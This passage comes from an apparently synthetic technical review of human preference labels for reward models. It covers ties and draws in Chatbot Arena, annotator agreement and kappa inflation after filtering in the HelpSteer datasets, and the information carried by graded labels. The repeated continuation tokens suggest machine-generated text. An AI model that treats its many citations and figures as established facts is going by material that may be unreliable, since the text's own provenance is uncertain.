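Only the first two support giving the responses similar scores. For the battle, an "equal" label would be false because one response is right and the other may be wrong. A better-informed annotator could resolve that case, but expertise wouldn't reveal which Mercury the user meant.

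Researchers often merge different meanings of a tie. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference* (2023), annotators comparing two models could choose "both good" or "both bad". The analysis counted both choices as ties, along with cases where the two models received equal numbers of votes. Votes can split equally even when every annotator has a firm preference, so this tie category may include pairs that no annotator considered equal.

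### Draws in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models with methods like those used for chess players. Each model has a rating, which rises after a win and falls after a loss. A draw moves the two ratings closer together, on the assumption that the models performed equally well. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 106,000 votes on text conversations, 24,000 on answers that used web search, and 30,000 on questions about images. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each set were draws.

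The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each outcome, including draws, from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. In one version, draws changed the ratings as usual, and in the other they had no effect. Skipping the updates for draws improved prediction accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. As a control, the researchers skipped the same number of updates at random, which made almost no difference.

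The gains in accuracy were small. Elo, the chess rating system, improved by an average of 3.0% relative to its starting accuracy. On the image questions, for example, its accuracy rose from 42.80% to 45.07%. The average relative gain was 1.1% for the Bradley-Terry version and less than 1% for the other two systems. Draws evidently added little to these ratings and slightly distorted them.

Tang and colleagues suspected that draws depend more on the question than on the models. They had the language model GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for questions rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of votes are normally draws, a ratio of 1.37 raises the share to 48%. This fits the Canberra case, where any competent model gives the same answer. Draws were not significantly more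 common on the hardest questions, although one might expect them to be if many draws meant that both models had failed.

By contrast, draws were only weakly related to how close the models' ratings were. They were slightly less common only in the tenth of votes with the largest rating differences, with ratios of 0.89 to 0.96. The researchers take this as further evidence that draws do not indicate equal ability. But the noisy-difference model also predicts a weak relationship when rating differences are modest. If equal models draw 35% of the time, models far enough apart for the stronger one to win 64% of forced choices should still draw about 33% of the time, a ratio of 0.93. The link between draws and easy questions is therefore more informative.

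Reward-model developers have reason to keep ties, because a reward model scores individual responses. If two responses both correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital, a tie is accurate information about that pair. The same tie is nearly useless for ranking the models, because an arena rating summarises a model's performance across all kinds of questions, and a draw on an easy question reveals little about that.

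### When more than one answer is reasonable

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers check whether a language model can replace human raters. Developers usually have people and models pick a single rating for each item and then measure how often the two agree. "Rating indeterminacy" means that a rater considers more than one rating correct, for instance because a comment is toxic on one interpretation of the instructions and harmless on another.

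The researchers compare a forced choice with a response set, in which the rater marks every rating that could reasonably apply. They prove that forced choices are not enough to work out how common each response set is unless the available options cover every case. If 65 of 100 raters answer "yes" and 35 "no", all of them may have been sure. The same counts would result if 50 were sure of "yes", 20 were sure of "no", and 30 considered both reasonable and split evenly.

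This matters when people and models resolve such cases differently. In tests with 11 rating tasks and 9 language models, standard validation sometimes selected a model that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets. In a toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small second to last under forced choice, but Mistral Small matched human response sets better.

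However, Guerdan and colleagues simulated those human response sets, because existing datasets contained only people's forced choices. They varied the assumed share of raters who would also have accepted the other answer, and the 31% figure depends on such assumptions. Their experiments also used classification-style ratings, such as whether a text is toxic or factually consistent, rather than comparisons between two responses.

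The proof covers pairwise comparisons, and Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding an unambiguously defined tie option to them. A button marked only "tie" would be ambiguous, since an annotator could press it for any of the four reasons in the table.

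## Do annotators agree on how much better a response is?

Two annotators can agree that Response 1 is better but disagree about whether it is slightly or much better. They can also pick opposite winners. Binarising the labels removes disagreements about strength but not about which response won. Published agreement figures often combine both kinds of disagreement. They also depend on the answer format and on which labels the developer discarded before calculating them.

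### How a tie option lowers the agreement rate

The simplest measure is the raw agreement rate, the share of comparisons in which two annotators give the same answer. It usually falls when the format has more options, even if the annotators see the same differences. The table shows this for the renewable-energy pair, using the invented gap of 0.5 and the thresholds from the first section.

| Format | Two annotators give the same answer | Agreement if both answer at random |
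|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 53% | 50% |
| Choice with a tie | 38% | 33% |
| Choice with a tie, counting only cases where both name a winner | 55% | 50% |
| Signed scale without a 0 | 22% | 17% |

Annotators in an older set of human judgments also agreed more often when ties were excluded. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models to 80 two-part questions. On the first part, annotators agreed in 63% of 721 cases with ties included and in 81% of 479 cases without them. On the second part, the figures were 67% and 82%.

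If the 479 cases are a subset of the 721, these figures are enough to work out roughly how the annotators disagreed.

| Answers from two annotators | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 388 | 54% |
| Both a tie | 66 | 9% |
| One tie, one winner | 176 | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 91 | 13% |

In about two thirds of the disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. Some of these may only reflect different thresholds for declaring a tie, as with Dana and Eli. The 63% figure therefore makes people look more divided about direction than they are. The 81% figure makes them look less divided than they are, because it leaves out every pair that either annotator called a tie.

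Both figures also depend on which models wrote the answers. The six models in MT-Bench ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, so many pairs had an obvious winner. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), agreement rose substantially when the researchers narrowed the comparison from six systems, several similar in quality, to three that were clearly different. The MT-Bench figures are therefore a poor guide to how often people would agree about two strong models today.

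Ties also make it harder to combine several people's answers. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. *ResponseRank* reports that 26.32% of MultiPref annotations are ties, after filtering by length. If the experts declared ties at that rate and independently of each other, only one of them would declare a tie in 39% of comparisons. In practice, they presumably tend to declare ties on the same pairs, which would lower this figure, but such mismatches could still account for much of the disagreement.

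With only two experts, a disagreement leaves no majority, so an arbitrary rule has to settle about half the labels. The choice of rule can affect model rankings. In *Whose Gold?*, a rule that favored A over a tie and a tie over B disrupted the ranking of the six models, but the reverse order did not.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individuals declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of comparisons, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus ranking. The paper suggests that excessive ties obscure real differences in quality. But more ties also leave fewer winners from which to build a person's ranking, so that ranking would be noisier even if every tie were justified.

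### Why filtering raises kappa

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used weighted kappa to measure agreement on strength grades in HelpSteer2-Preference at three stages of cleaning. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels, rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three most similar annotations for each comparison, at most 2 apart, and reached 0.878 when they also removed averaged ties.

They took the first increase as a sign that removing outliers improves agreement. But the filter removes disagreements, so kappa would rise even if the annotators' ratings were unrelated. For example, the filter drops a pair with the annotations −3, −1, 2 and 3, so the final kappa doesn't count the disagreement between the two people who preferred one response and the two who preferred the other.

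If a fifth annotator had answered 1, the three most similar annotations would be 1, 2 and 3, and the pair would stay in the dataset with a label of 2. The final data would include only annotations that favor Response 2, although two of the five annotators preferred Response 1 and one of those thought it much better. The average squared difference between two annotations would fall from 11.6 among all five to 2 among the three that were kept.

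Random labels show how strong this effect is. Suppose three annotators each roll a die to choose one of the six grades. There are 216 equally likely sets of three grades, and 60 of them survive the filter. In 27 sets all three grades favour Response 1, in another 27 they all favour Response 2, and the other 6 mix −1 and 1. Those 6 average −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to 0, so removing ties leaves only sets in which all three annotators favour the same response.

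In the 54 remaining sets, the average squared difference between two grades for the same pair is 4/3. It is 28/3 between grades from different pairs, because half of the pairs favour the first response and half favour the second. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − (4/3)/(28/3), or about 0.86.

| Stage | HelpSteer2-Preference | Random labels, three per pair |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 | 0 |
| After the spread filter | 0.843 | 0.83 |
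| After removing ties as well | 0.878 | 0.86 |

The random figures use the numbers on the scale, so −1 and 1 are 2 apart. Software that treats them as neighbouring categories would give 0.76 and 0.77 instead.

The raw kappa of 0.489 is the only one of the three that measures how well NVIDIA's annotators agreed, and it is well above chance. The final 0.878 is weak evidence of agreement on strength, because once annotators all agree on which response is better in every remaining pair, kappa would be around 0.77 to 0.86 even if they picked "slightly better", "better" and "much better" at random. Keeping only the most similar annotations raises it further.

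The filter excluded only about 10% of NVIDIA's tasks, whereas it would exclude 72% of the random sets of three grades. Real agreement explains part of that difference, but so do the extra annotators. If four annotators graded each pair at random, the filter would exclude 33% of pairs. With five, it would never exclude any, because at least three annotators would favour the same response and their grades would be at most 2 apart.

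The kappa for the pairs that remain after filtering does not predict how often a new annotator would agree with the label. The filter may still be a good way to prepare training data, because a reward model may well learn more from those pairs.

### An audit of stronger grades

If strength grades are informative, a strong grade from one annotator should make it more likely that another annotator prefers the same response. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, a September 2026 paper on a training method, checks this with HelpSteer3-Preference.

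The audit set aside one annotator's grade at a time. If the remaining annotators agreed on which response was better, it used the absolute value of their average grade as the evidence. It then checked whether the omitted annotator preferred the same response. The last column in the table shows what this procedure would give for the die's random labels after the same filter.

| Evidence from the other annotators | Grades checked | Agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference | Agreement with random labels |
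|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% | 90% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% | 100% |

The 100% figures follow from NVIDIA's published rules, which had already limited the dataset to three annotations per pair, at most 2 apart. If two of the grades are 1 and 2, the third cannot be −1, because −1 and 2 are 3 apart. The third annotator can prefer the other response only when the first two both chose "slightly better" (an evidence score of exactly 1), so no reversal is possible at higher scores.

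The audit's counts fit this explanation. When all three annotators agree, the audit can make three checks, and all of them show agreement. When they split two to one, it can make only one, because the remaining two annotators agree only if the dissenter's grade is set aside. That check always shows a reversal. The audit drew 7,165 checks from 2,467 pairs, which implies 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split ones. The 3.65% of reversals in the first row of the table also comes to 118.

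The paper reports a correlation of 0.29 between evidence and agreement, with a p-value of about 0.0001. That p-value comes from shuffling the evidence scores among pairs and checking how often a correlation as large appears by chance. Shuffling also breaks the connection that the filter created, so a large enough set of random labels would also give a low p-value.

The paper states that its result applies only when the remaining annotators agree, and that it does not show whether the grades work as confidence ratings. Both caveats are correct, but neither accounts for the filter. The audit does not show whether a stronger grade makes agreement more likely, and testing that requires the annotations from before the filter.

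The small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had no such filter, and even "much better" preferences did not always hold. The researchers considered only the slight preferences too inconsistent, so they tested their reward model on the strong ones, which left 291 of 673 pairs with a winner.

### Strong preferences in opposite directions

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed and released individual annotations for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the HelpSteer2 pairs that NVIDIA had excluded for high disagreement. MultiPref annotators compared the responses directly. For HelpSteer2, the researchers took the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings and counted 1 point as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one.

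They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of those preferences was more than slight.

| Measure | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences in both directions | 11% | 15% |

In the last row, one annotator strongly prefers Response 1 and another strongly prefers Response 2, so neither grade predicts the other annotator's choice. These cases cannot occur in the released HelpSteer3-Preference data.

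The kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 is also lower than the 0.489 for direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, which uses the same collection of prompts and responses. This may mean that people agree more when they compare two responses than when they rate each one separately. The evidence is weak, though, because kappa also depends on the scale, and the comparison scale has no 0, whereas differences between ratings can be 0.

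The researchers read pairs from both datasets to find out why annotators disagreed, and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, sometimes giving a pair several causes. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and an underspecified prompt to 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%.

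In one MultiPref example, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Someone who likes thorough advice and someone who wants a quick answer can strongly disagree about this pair even if both grade it carefully.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from such differences between people rather than simple noise. Opposite grades alone can't establish this, because noise can also produce strong disagreements. With the noise and thresholds assumed for the renewable-energy pair, two annotators with identical tastes would grade opposite responses "better" or "much better" about 14% of the time. Those thresholds are invented, so the similarity to the 11% and 15% is a coincidence.

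The case for real differences therefore depends on the causes the researchers identified. They inferred these from the responses and agreed moderately with one another, with an unweighted kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Still, people probably have some lasting tastes in length and formatting. A direct test would have the same annotators judge the same pairs again. If the disagreement were all noise, annotators would agree with their own earlier answers no more often than with other people's.

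The distinction between disagreement and a tie matters because a reward model gives each response one score for everyone. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict combined helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer2. On average, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, 1.34 points apart when annotators had significant preferences in both directions, and 0.86 points apart when most annotators considered the responses tied. The model therefore treated pairs that divided people more like clear wins than like ties.

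They also trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each response, so that a wide range can indicate divided opinion. They measured how well these models separated diverging pairs from the rest on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 0.458 and the best of the new models scored 0.615. The two models predicted winners with nearly the same accuracy. The new model's score is an improvement, but it is still too low to identify most diverging pairs reliably.

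### The same scale in the hands of two vendors

Annotators within a group may agree with each other but use the grades differently from another group. HelpSteer3-Preference offers some evidence of this. Scale AI supplied annotators for the general, science and coding prompts, and Translated supplied them for the multilingual ones. Both groups used the same six grades, but Wang and colleagues found that Translated's averaged labels had a single peak near 0, while each of Scale AI's subsets had two peaks.

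They again offer two explanations, the vendor's training and the difficulty of the prompts. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, when users may have kept their requests simple because models were weaker.

HelpSteer2-Preference is a useful third case, since Scale AI supplied its annotators too.

| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Averaged labels |
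|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 general and science | Scale AI | WildChat, a newer collection | Peaks near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3 coding | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Peaks near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3 multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | One peak near 0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | One peak near 0 |

Neither explanation alone fits all four rows. Scale AI's annotators produced both shapes, and both also appeared with ShareGPT prompts. Scale AI could have changed how it trained annotators between the two projects, or coding responses could differ more in quality, since a program that fails is much worse than one that runs. Giving both vendors the same pairs would separate the effect of their annotators' habits from the effect of prompt difficulty.

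Until someone does that, a developer can't assume that "better" from one vendor means the same as "better" from the other. The problem mainly affects strength grades. If Translated's annotators hedge more, they may choose −1 where Scale AI's would choose −2, but both groups would still pick the same winner.

The difference in spread also affects weighted kappa, which divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance. The expected disagreement is about twice the variance of the labels, so the same observed disagreement gives a lower kappa when the labels are less spread out. The multilingual labels have a standard deviation of 1.70, compared with 2.04 for the general ones. The multilingual subset's lower kappa after filtering (0.857, compared with 0.894 to 0.897 for the other three) therefore may not mean that Translated's annotators agreed less.

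Estimated from the spread of the averaged labels, the chance penalty is about 5.8 for the multilingual subset and 8.3 for the general one. Multiplying by one minus kappa gives average observed penalties of about 0.83 and 0.87. By this estimate, Translated's annotators disagreed no more than Scale AI's. Translated's kappa was lower because its annotators used less of the scale.

### Sliders and choices for text and speech

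A more detailed scale does not necessarily produce more agreement. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate two chatbot responses on a slider from 1 to 100, with the numbers hidden, and then choose A, B or a tie. They randomly assigned participants to read the responses or hear them in a synthetic voice. The analysis covered 94 people and 100 prompts, with about nine ratings for each response in each medium.

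They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle any number of raters.

| Answers compared | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Slider ratings | 0.315 | 0.228 |
| A, tie or B, with a tie halfway between A and B | 0.157 | 0.217 |
| A, tie or B, with every mismatch equally bad | 0.010 | 0.031 |

Agreement was twice as high on the slider as on the ordered choice for speech, but nearly equal on the two for text. The figures in the last row are near zero partly because the researchers varied which response came first, so when two people preferred the same response, one could record it as A and the other as B.

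Even the first two rows are not directly comparable. The slider figure measures agreement on the quality of individual responses, and people can agree that both answers to one question are good and both answers to another are poor without agreeing on which answer to either question is better. In a follow-up analysis of 30 prompts, the average slider ratings for speech had a reliability of 0.66, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers randomly split the listeners in half, the two halves preferred the same response only 56% of the time.

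The study's reliability figures also show how slowly extra raters help. If one rater's score has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). For text, ρ was 0.241, which gives 0.49 for three raters and 0.74 for nine. NVIDIA kept three annotations for most pairs, but its annotators had more training and used a different scale, so their reliability may well be higher.

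People also needed a larger difference to name a winner in text than in speech. When readers chose A or B, their two slider ratings were 41.7 points apart on average, compared with 27.9 for listeners. For ties, the average difference was under 4 points in both groups. A developer who uses a cut-off chosen for text to convert slider ratings into winners and ties could therefore record many real preferences about speech as ties.

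Broukhim and colleagues recommend collecting slider ratings for speech, mainly because people rated whichever response came second about 2.6 points higher. A developer can subtract that amount from a slider rating but can't correct a single choice between A and B this way. The study gives less reason to prefer a slider for text, which annotators can usually read side by side.

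## How much information does each kind of label carry?

Adding answer options makes two annotators less likely to agree, but it can also make each answer more informative. A developer who knows whether a winner was "slightly better" or "much better" needs fewer labels to tell a small reward gap from a large one. Fisher information measures how much each label adds to the precision of the estimated reward gap.

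If each label has information I, a gap estimated from n independent labels on the same pair has a standard error of about 1/√(n × I). With information of 0.25 per label, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.2. Doubling the information per label reduces the standard error as much as doubling the number of labels.

### Two equally good responses

The calculation below uses the noisy-difference model with logistic noise, and assumes that all annotators share the same known thresholds. When the reward gap changes slightly, some labels move from one category to the next. A category is informative if its share of the labels changes a lot relative to its size:

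information = sum over categories of (rate of change of the share)² / share.

For each category, let a be the proportion of labels below its lower threshold and b the proportion below its upper threshold, so the category's share of labels is b − a. With logistic noise, the rate of change of this share is (b − a)(1 − a − b), apart from the sign, so each category contributes (b − a)(1 − a − b)² to the information.

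In a forced choice between equally good responses, each answer contributes 1/2 × (1/2)² of information, for a total of 0.25. With a tie option and three equally likely answers, each winner contributes 1/3 × (2/3)² and the tie contributes 1/3 × 0², for a total of 0.296. For J equally likely categories, the total is (1 − 1/J²)/3.

| Equally likely categories | Information per label | Labels needed to match 100 forced choices |
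|---|---|---|
| 2 (forced choice) | 0.250 | 100 |
| 3 (with a tie option) | 0.296 | 84 |
| 4 (two grades in each direction) | 0.3125 | 80 |
| 6 (three grades in each direction) | 0.324 | 77 |
| Unlimited | 0.333 | 75 |

The gain in information comes from the two winner labels, which no longer include the answers of people who barely saw a difference. The tie label adds nothing here, because the share of ties is hardly different when one response is slightly better than the other than when they are equal.

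For any gap and any thresholds, the formula simplifies to (1 − the sum of the cubed shares)/3. Campbell, Julious and Altman (1995), in *Estimating sample sizes for binary, ordered categorical, and continuous outcomes*, use the same factor to plan medical trials. They point out that a trial with only two outcome categories may need a third more patients than one with a continuous outcome, and that using more than five categories adds little. *D-optimal Designs with Ordered Categorical Data* (2015) gives a more general formula that also covers thresholds the analyst has to estimate.

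Grades carry less information when most answers fall into one category. In a worked example from the University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Ordered Categorical Data*, four outcomes have shares of about 29%, 49%, 15% and 7%. This scale is 86% as efficient as a continuous outcome, compared with 94% if the four shares were equal.

### Pairs with an obvious winner

The benefit of grades is much larger when one response is clearly better. With a reward gap of 2, 88% of annotators pick the better response in a forced choice. That choice carries 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, units of information, less than half the amount for equal responses. Most annotators would also pick the better response if the gap were 3, so their choices do little to distinguish the two gaps.

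The table compares this with labels that include a tie option (thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5) and labels with six grades (thresholds at 0, ±1 and ±2).

| Reward gap | Forced choice | With a tie option | Six grades | Six grades relative to forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.293 | 0.322 | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.248 | 0.317 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.151 | 0.286 | 2.7 times |
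| 3 | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.202 | 4.5 times |

At a gap of 2, half of the annotators choose the top grade and most of the rest choose one of the two grades below it. Because their answers still vary, the grades carry some information about the size of the gap.

Grades therefore add the most information when the winner is obvious, which is when a developer least needs help identifying it. Estimating a gap of 2 with a standard error of 1 takes about 10 forced choices or 4 graded labels. Estimating a gap of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 forced choices or 310 graded labels. A developer who only wants to know which of two similar responses is better will gain little from grades.

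The size of the gap between two responses matters when training has to trade quality on one kind of prompt for quality on another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this with two models that each win on one prompt. Suppose one model gives the right dose of a medicine and the other writes a slightly better birthday poem. Two users may agree on both winners but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels would be identical, so no training method could choose the right model for both users from those labels. Strength grades could reveal the difference if users gave stronger grades on the prompts they cared about more.

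*Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026) proves, for its own statistical model, that converting ratings into a ranking always loses Fisher information, even if the ranking keeps ties. For example, a pair of responses both rated 6 and a pair both rated 2 each become a tie.

The same calculation can help developers decide which pairs to send to annotators. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses Fisher information to select pairs that differ in varied ways and whose winner is hard for the current reward model to predict. The second criterion matters a great deal under a forced choice, because a label at a gap of 3 carries less than a fifth as much information as one at a gap of 0. It matters less with six grades, where a label at a gap of 3 still carries more than 60% as much.

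### When grades do not follow the gap

The figures above assume that everyone uses the same thresholds. Suppose a strict annotator says "much better" only when the perceived difference is above 3, while the developer assumes a threshold of 2. At a true gap of 2, this annotator would say "much better" 27% of the time. The developer would infer a gap of 1 from that share alone. The stricter threshold would not change which response the annotator prefers. *ResponseRank* reduces this problem by comparing the strength of preferences only within a group, such as the labels from one annotator.

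Careless grading can also remove the gain. If annotators choose the winner carefully but pick the grade at random, a graded label carries no more information than a forced choice. If they pay less attention to the responses, every format carries less information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the reward gap by an attention factor and shows that information falls with the square of that factor, so halving attention leaves a quarter of the information. For two equal responses, a drop in attention of about 11% would cancel the gain from using four grades instead of two.

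Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that grades can make a ranking worse. They compare ranking items by their average signed grade with reducing each grade to a win or a loss and counting wins. With enough comparisons, counting wins makes fewer mistakes. In the two settings they simulated, which had four grades in each direction, their formula implies that averaging needs 22% to 28% more comparisons to rank two nearly equal items as accurately as counting wins does.

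However, their model assumes that the strength of a grade does not depend on the gap between the items. A larger gap makes the better item win more often, but a win is just as likely to be graded "slightly better" as it would be between two nearly equal items. Strength is therefore noise in this model, so discarding it has to help. If grades follow thresholds instead, the result reverses. For equal responses and the six grades in the table above, averaging the grades from −3 to 3 yields information of about 0.320, compared with 0.250 for counting wins.

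Xu and colleagues chose their model partly because strong grades are rarer than weak ones in basketball scores, film ratings and GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers. Thresholds could also produce that pattern, so it doesn't show which model is right. A better test is whether strong grades are more common on pairs with large gaps.

### Llama 2's accuracy at each grade

Meta's results for *Llama 2* provide such a test. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of annotations and checked how often the models gave the higher score to the response the annotator chose.

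| Reward model and test data | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness data | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety model, helpfulness data | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Safety model, safety data | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness model, safety data | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% |

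Accuracy falls at every step in all four rows. If grades were unrelated to the gap, it would be about the same in every column. The reward models score each response without access to the grade, so the decline is good evidence that Meta's grades contain information about how different the responses are. It does not show that the grades fit one set of thresholds, or that each step is the same size.

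The "significantly better" labels are not necessarily the most useful for training, because a reward model may learn little from a label it can already predict. If the model already gives a sensible answer a 98% chance of beating gibberish, another label confirming this will barely change the model.

Labels on near-ties have the opposite problem. The model gives each response about a 50% chance of winning, so every label causes a large adjustment, but the next label on a similar pair is almost as likely to reverse that adjustment as to reinforce it. The most useful labels for learning which response wins are those that annotators give reliably and the model does not yet predict.

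The first two rows of the table show this difference. The safety model, which Meta trained mostly on safety data, predicted only 64.6% of the "significantly better" labels on helpfulness, while the helpfulness model predicted 80.7%. Those labels therefore followed a pattern that the safety model had not learned. On the "negligibly better / unsure" labels, the helpfulness model was only 2.5 percentage points more accurate.

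Meta's researchers emphasise that accuracy on distinct responses matters most for improving the chat model. This is plausible, since confusing a very good response with a very bad one does more damage than confusing two similar ones. But it doesn't follow that developers should keep buying labels for pairs the reward model already predicts correctly.

### Grades as estimates of what the population prefers

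*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats a grade as an estimate of how many people would prefer Response 1 and converts it to a soft label. A tie becomes 0.5, as in WebGPT, and "slightly better" might become 0.75, meaning that 75% of the population would prefer that response. The paper suggests including this definition in the annotators' instructions.

A soft label gives the probability that one response is better, which is different from grading how much better it is. A response that wins only because the other has a spelling mistake should have a soft label close to 1, even though the difference is small.

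Their one assumption is that annotators' labels are correct on average, whatever the scale. Suppose 70% of the population prefers Response 1. In a forced choice, 70% of labels should then be 1 and the rest 0. With a tie option, 40% could be 1 and 60% could be 0.5, which also averages to 0.7. The training loss is

loss = −Z × log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − Z) × log σ(r₂ − r₁),

where Z is the soft label. Because Z enters the loss linearly, labels with the same average give the same expected loss, and the reward model aims for the same gap on every scale. What changes is how much the labels vary around their average.

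A biased coin flip can turn any soft label into a forced choice. For example, a label of 0.75 becomes a win for Response 1 with probability 75%. A forced choice is therefore equivalent to a finer label plus extra randomness. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The guarantee covers only this limit, so a reward model trained on finer labels won't necessarily be more accurate.

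The assumption can also fail in the noisy-difference model, for example when an annotator declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is within 1 of zero. At a true gap of 2, the labels average 0.84 if ties count as 0.5, but 88% of people would choose the better response if they had to pick one. A reward model trained on many such labels would learn a gap of about 1.67 instead of 2.

### The experiments with simulated grades

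Liu and colleagues tested their method on a public dataset of about 77,000 comparisons. The dataset recorded only the winner of each pair, so they simulated the grades by converting a large existing reward model's scores into the estimated share of people preferring each response. They then trained two small models, with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters, and averaged five runs for each label format. They used RewardBench, a separate collection of comparisons, to test how well the models handled unfamiliar data.

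| Training labels | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Teacher's exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The formats performed nearly equally on held-out pairs. On RewardBench, finer labels improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and most of that gain came from adding a tie. When the researchers repeated the Llama experiment with hinge loss instead, five levels beat two by only 0.8 points.

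The simulated annotators were much more precise than the noisy-difference model allows. Each label was one of the two levels closest to the teacher's probability. At a probability of 0.7, a three-level label could be 1 or 0.5 but never 0, so it carries information of about 0.74. A five-level label, with levels at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, carries about 2.2. With logistic noise in each judgment, a label on any scale carries at most 0.333. The experiment therefore shows that reward models can benefit from precise soft labels, but it probably overstates the benefit of asking people for grades.

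In a second experiment, the researchers kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties.

| Share of ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

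Liu and colleagues conclude that including a certain proportion of ties improves reward models. The held-out results are consistent with this, though the gains are small. The RewardBench results show no consistent improvement, and both models did slightly worse with 50% ties than with none. More strikingly, accuracy held up with 75% ties, when only 8,192 pairs had a winner. Training only on ties fails because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

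Ties also made the models less overconfident. Without ties, Gemma's average loss measured against the teacher's probabilities was 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 it would have got by predicting 50–50 for every pair. With 25% ties, it was 0.60. But the simulation exaggerates this benefit, because its labels never favour the response the teacher rates lower. Without ties, the response the teacher rates higher wins every time, even if the teacher gave it only a 55% chance, so the reward model learns to make the gap between the two responses' scores as large as possible. Real annotators sometimes pick the other response, which limits the gap.

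In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025), five human annotators made binary choices and five others used a five-point scale. Reward models trained on the binary and five-point labels reached accuracies of 74.2% and 75.8%, respectively. The five-point scale did better, as expected, but with five people in each group, the difference could easily be due to who was in which group.

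In the robotics study *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), users compared pairs of robot movements. The robot learned its reward function faster from answers on a graded scale than from choices with a softer, tie-like option. Both groups of results are more relevant to real grading than the simulations, but neither shows how large the gain would be for a major preference dataset.

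### The cost of asking for a grade

A finer scale is worth using if it increases the information per label proportionally more than the cost per label. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) derives a similar rule for questionnaires. It estimates from film ratings that a five-point answer carries 1.73 times as much information as a like or dislike, so the longer scale gives more information in total unless it reduces the number of completed answers by more than that factor.

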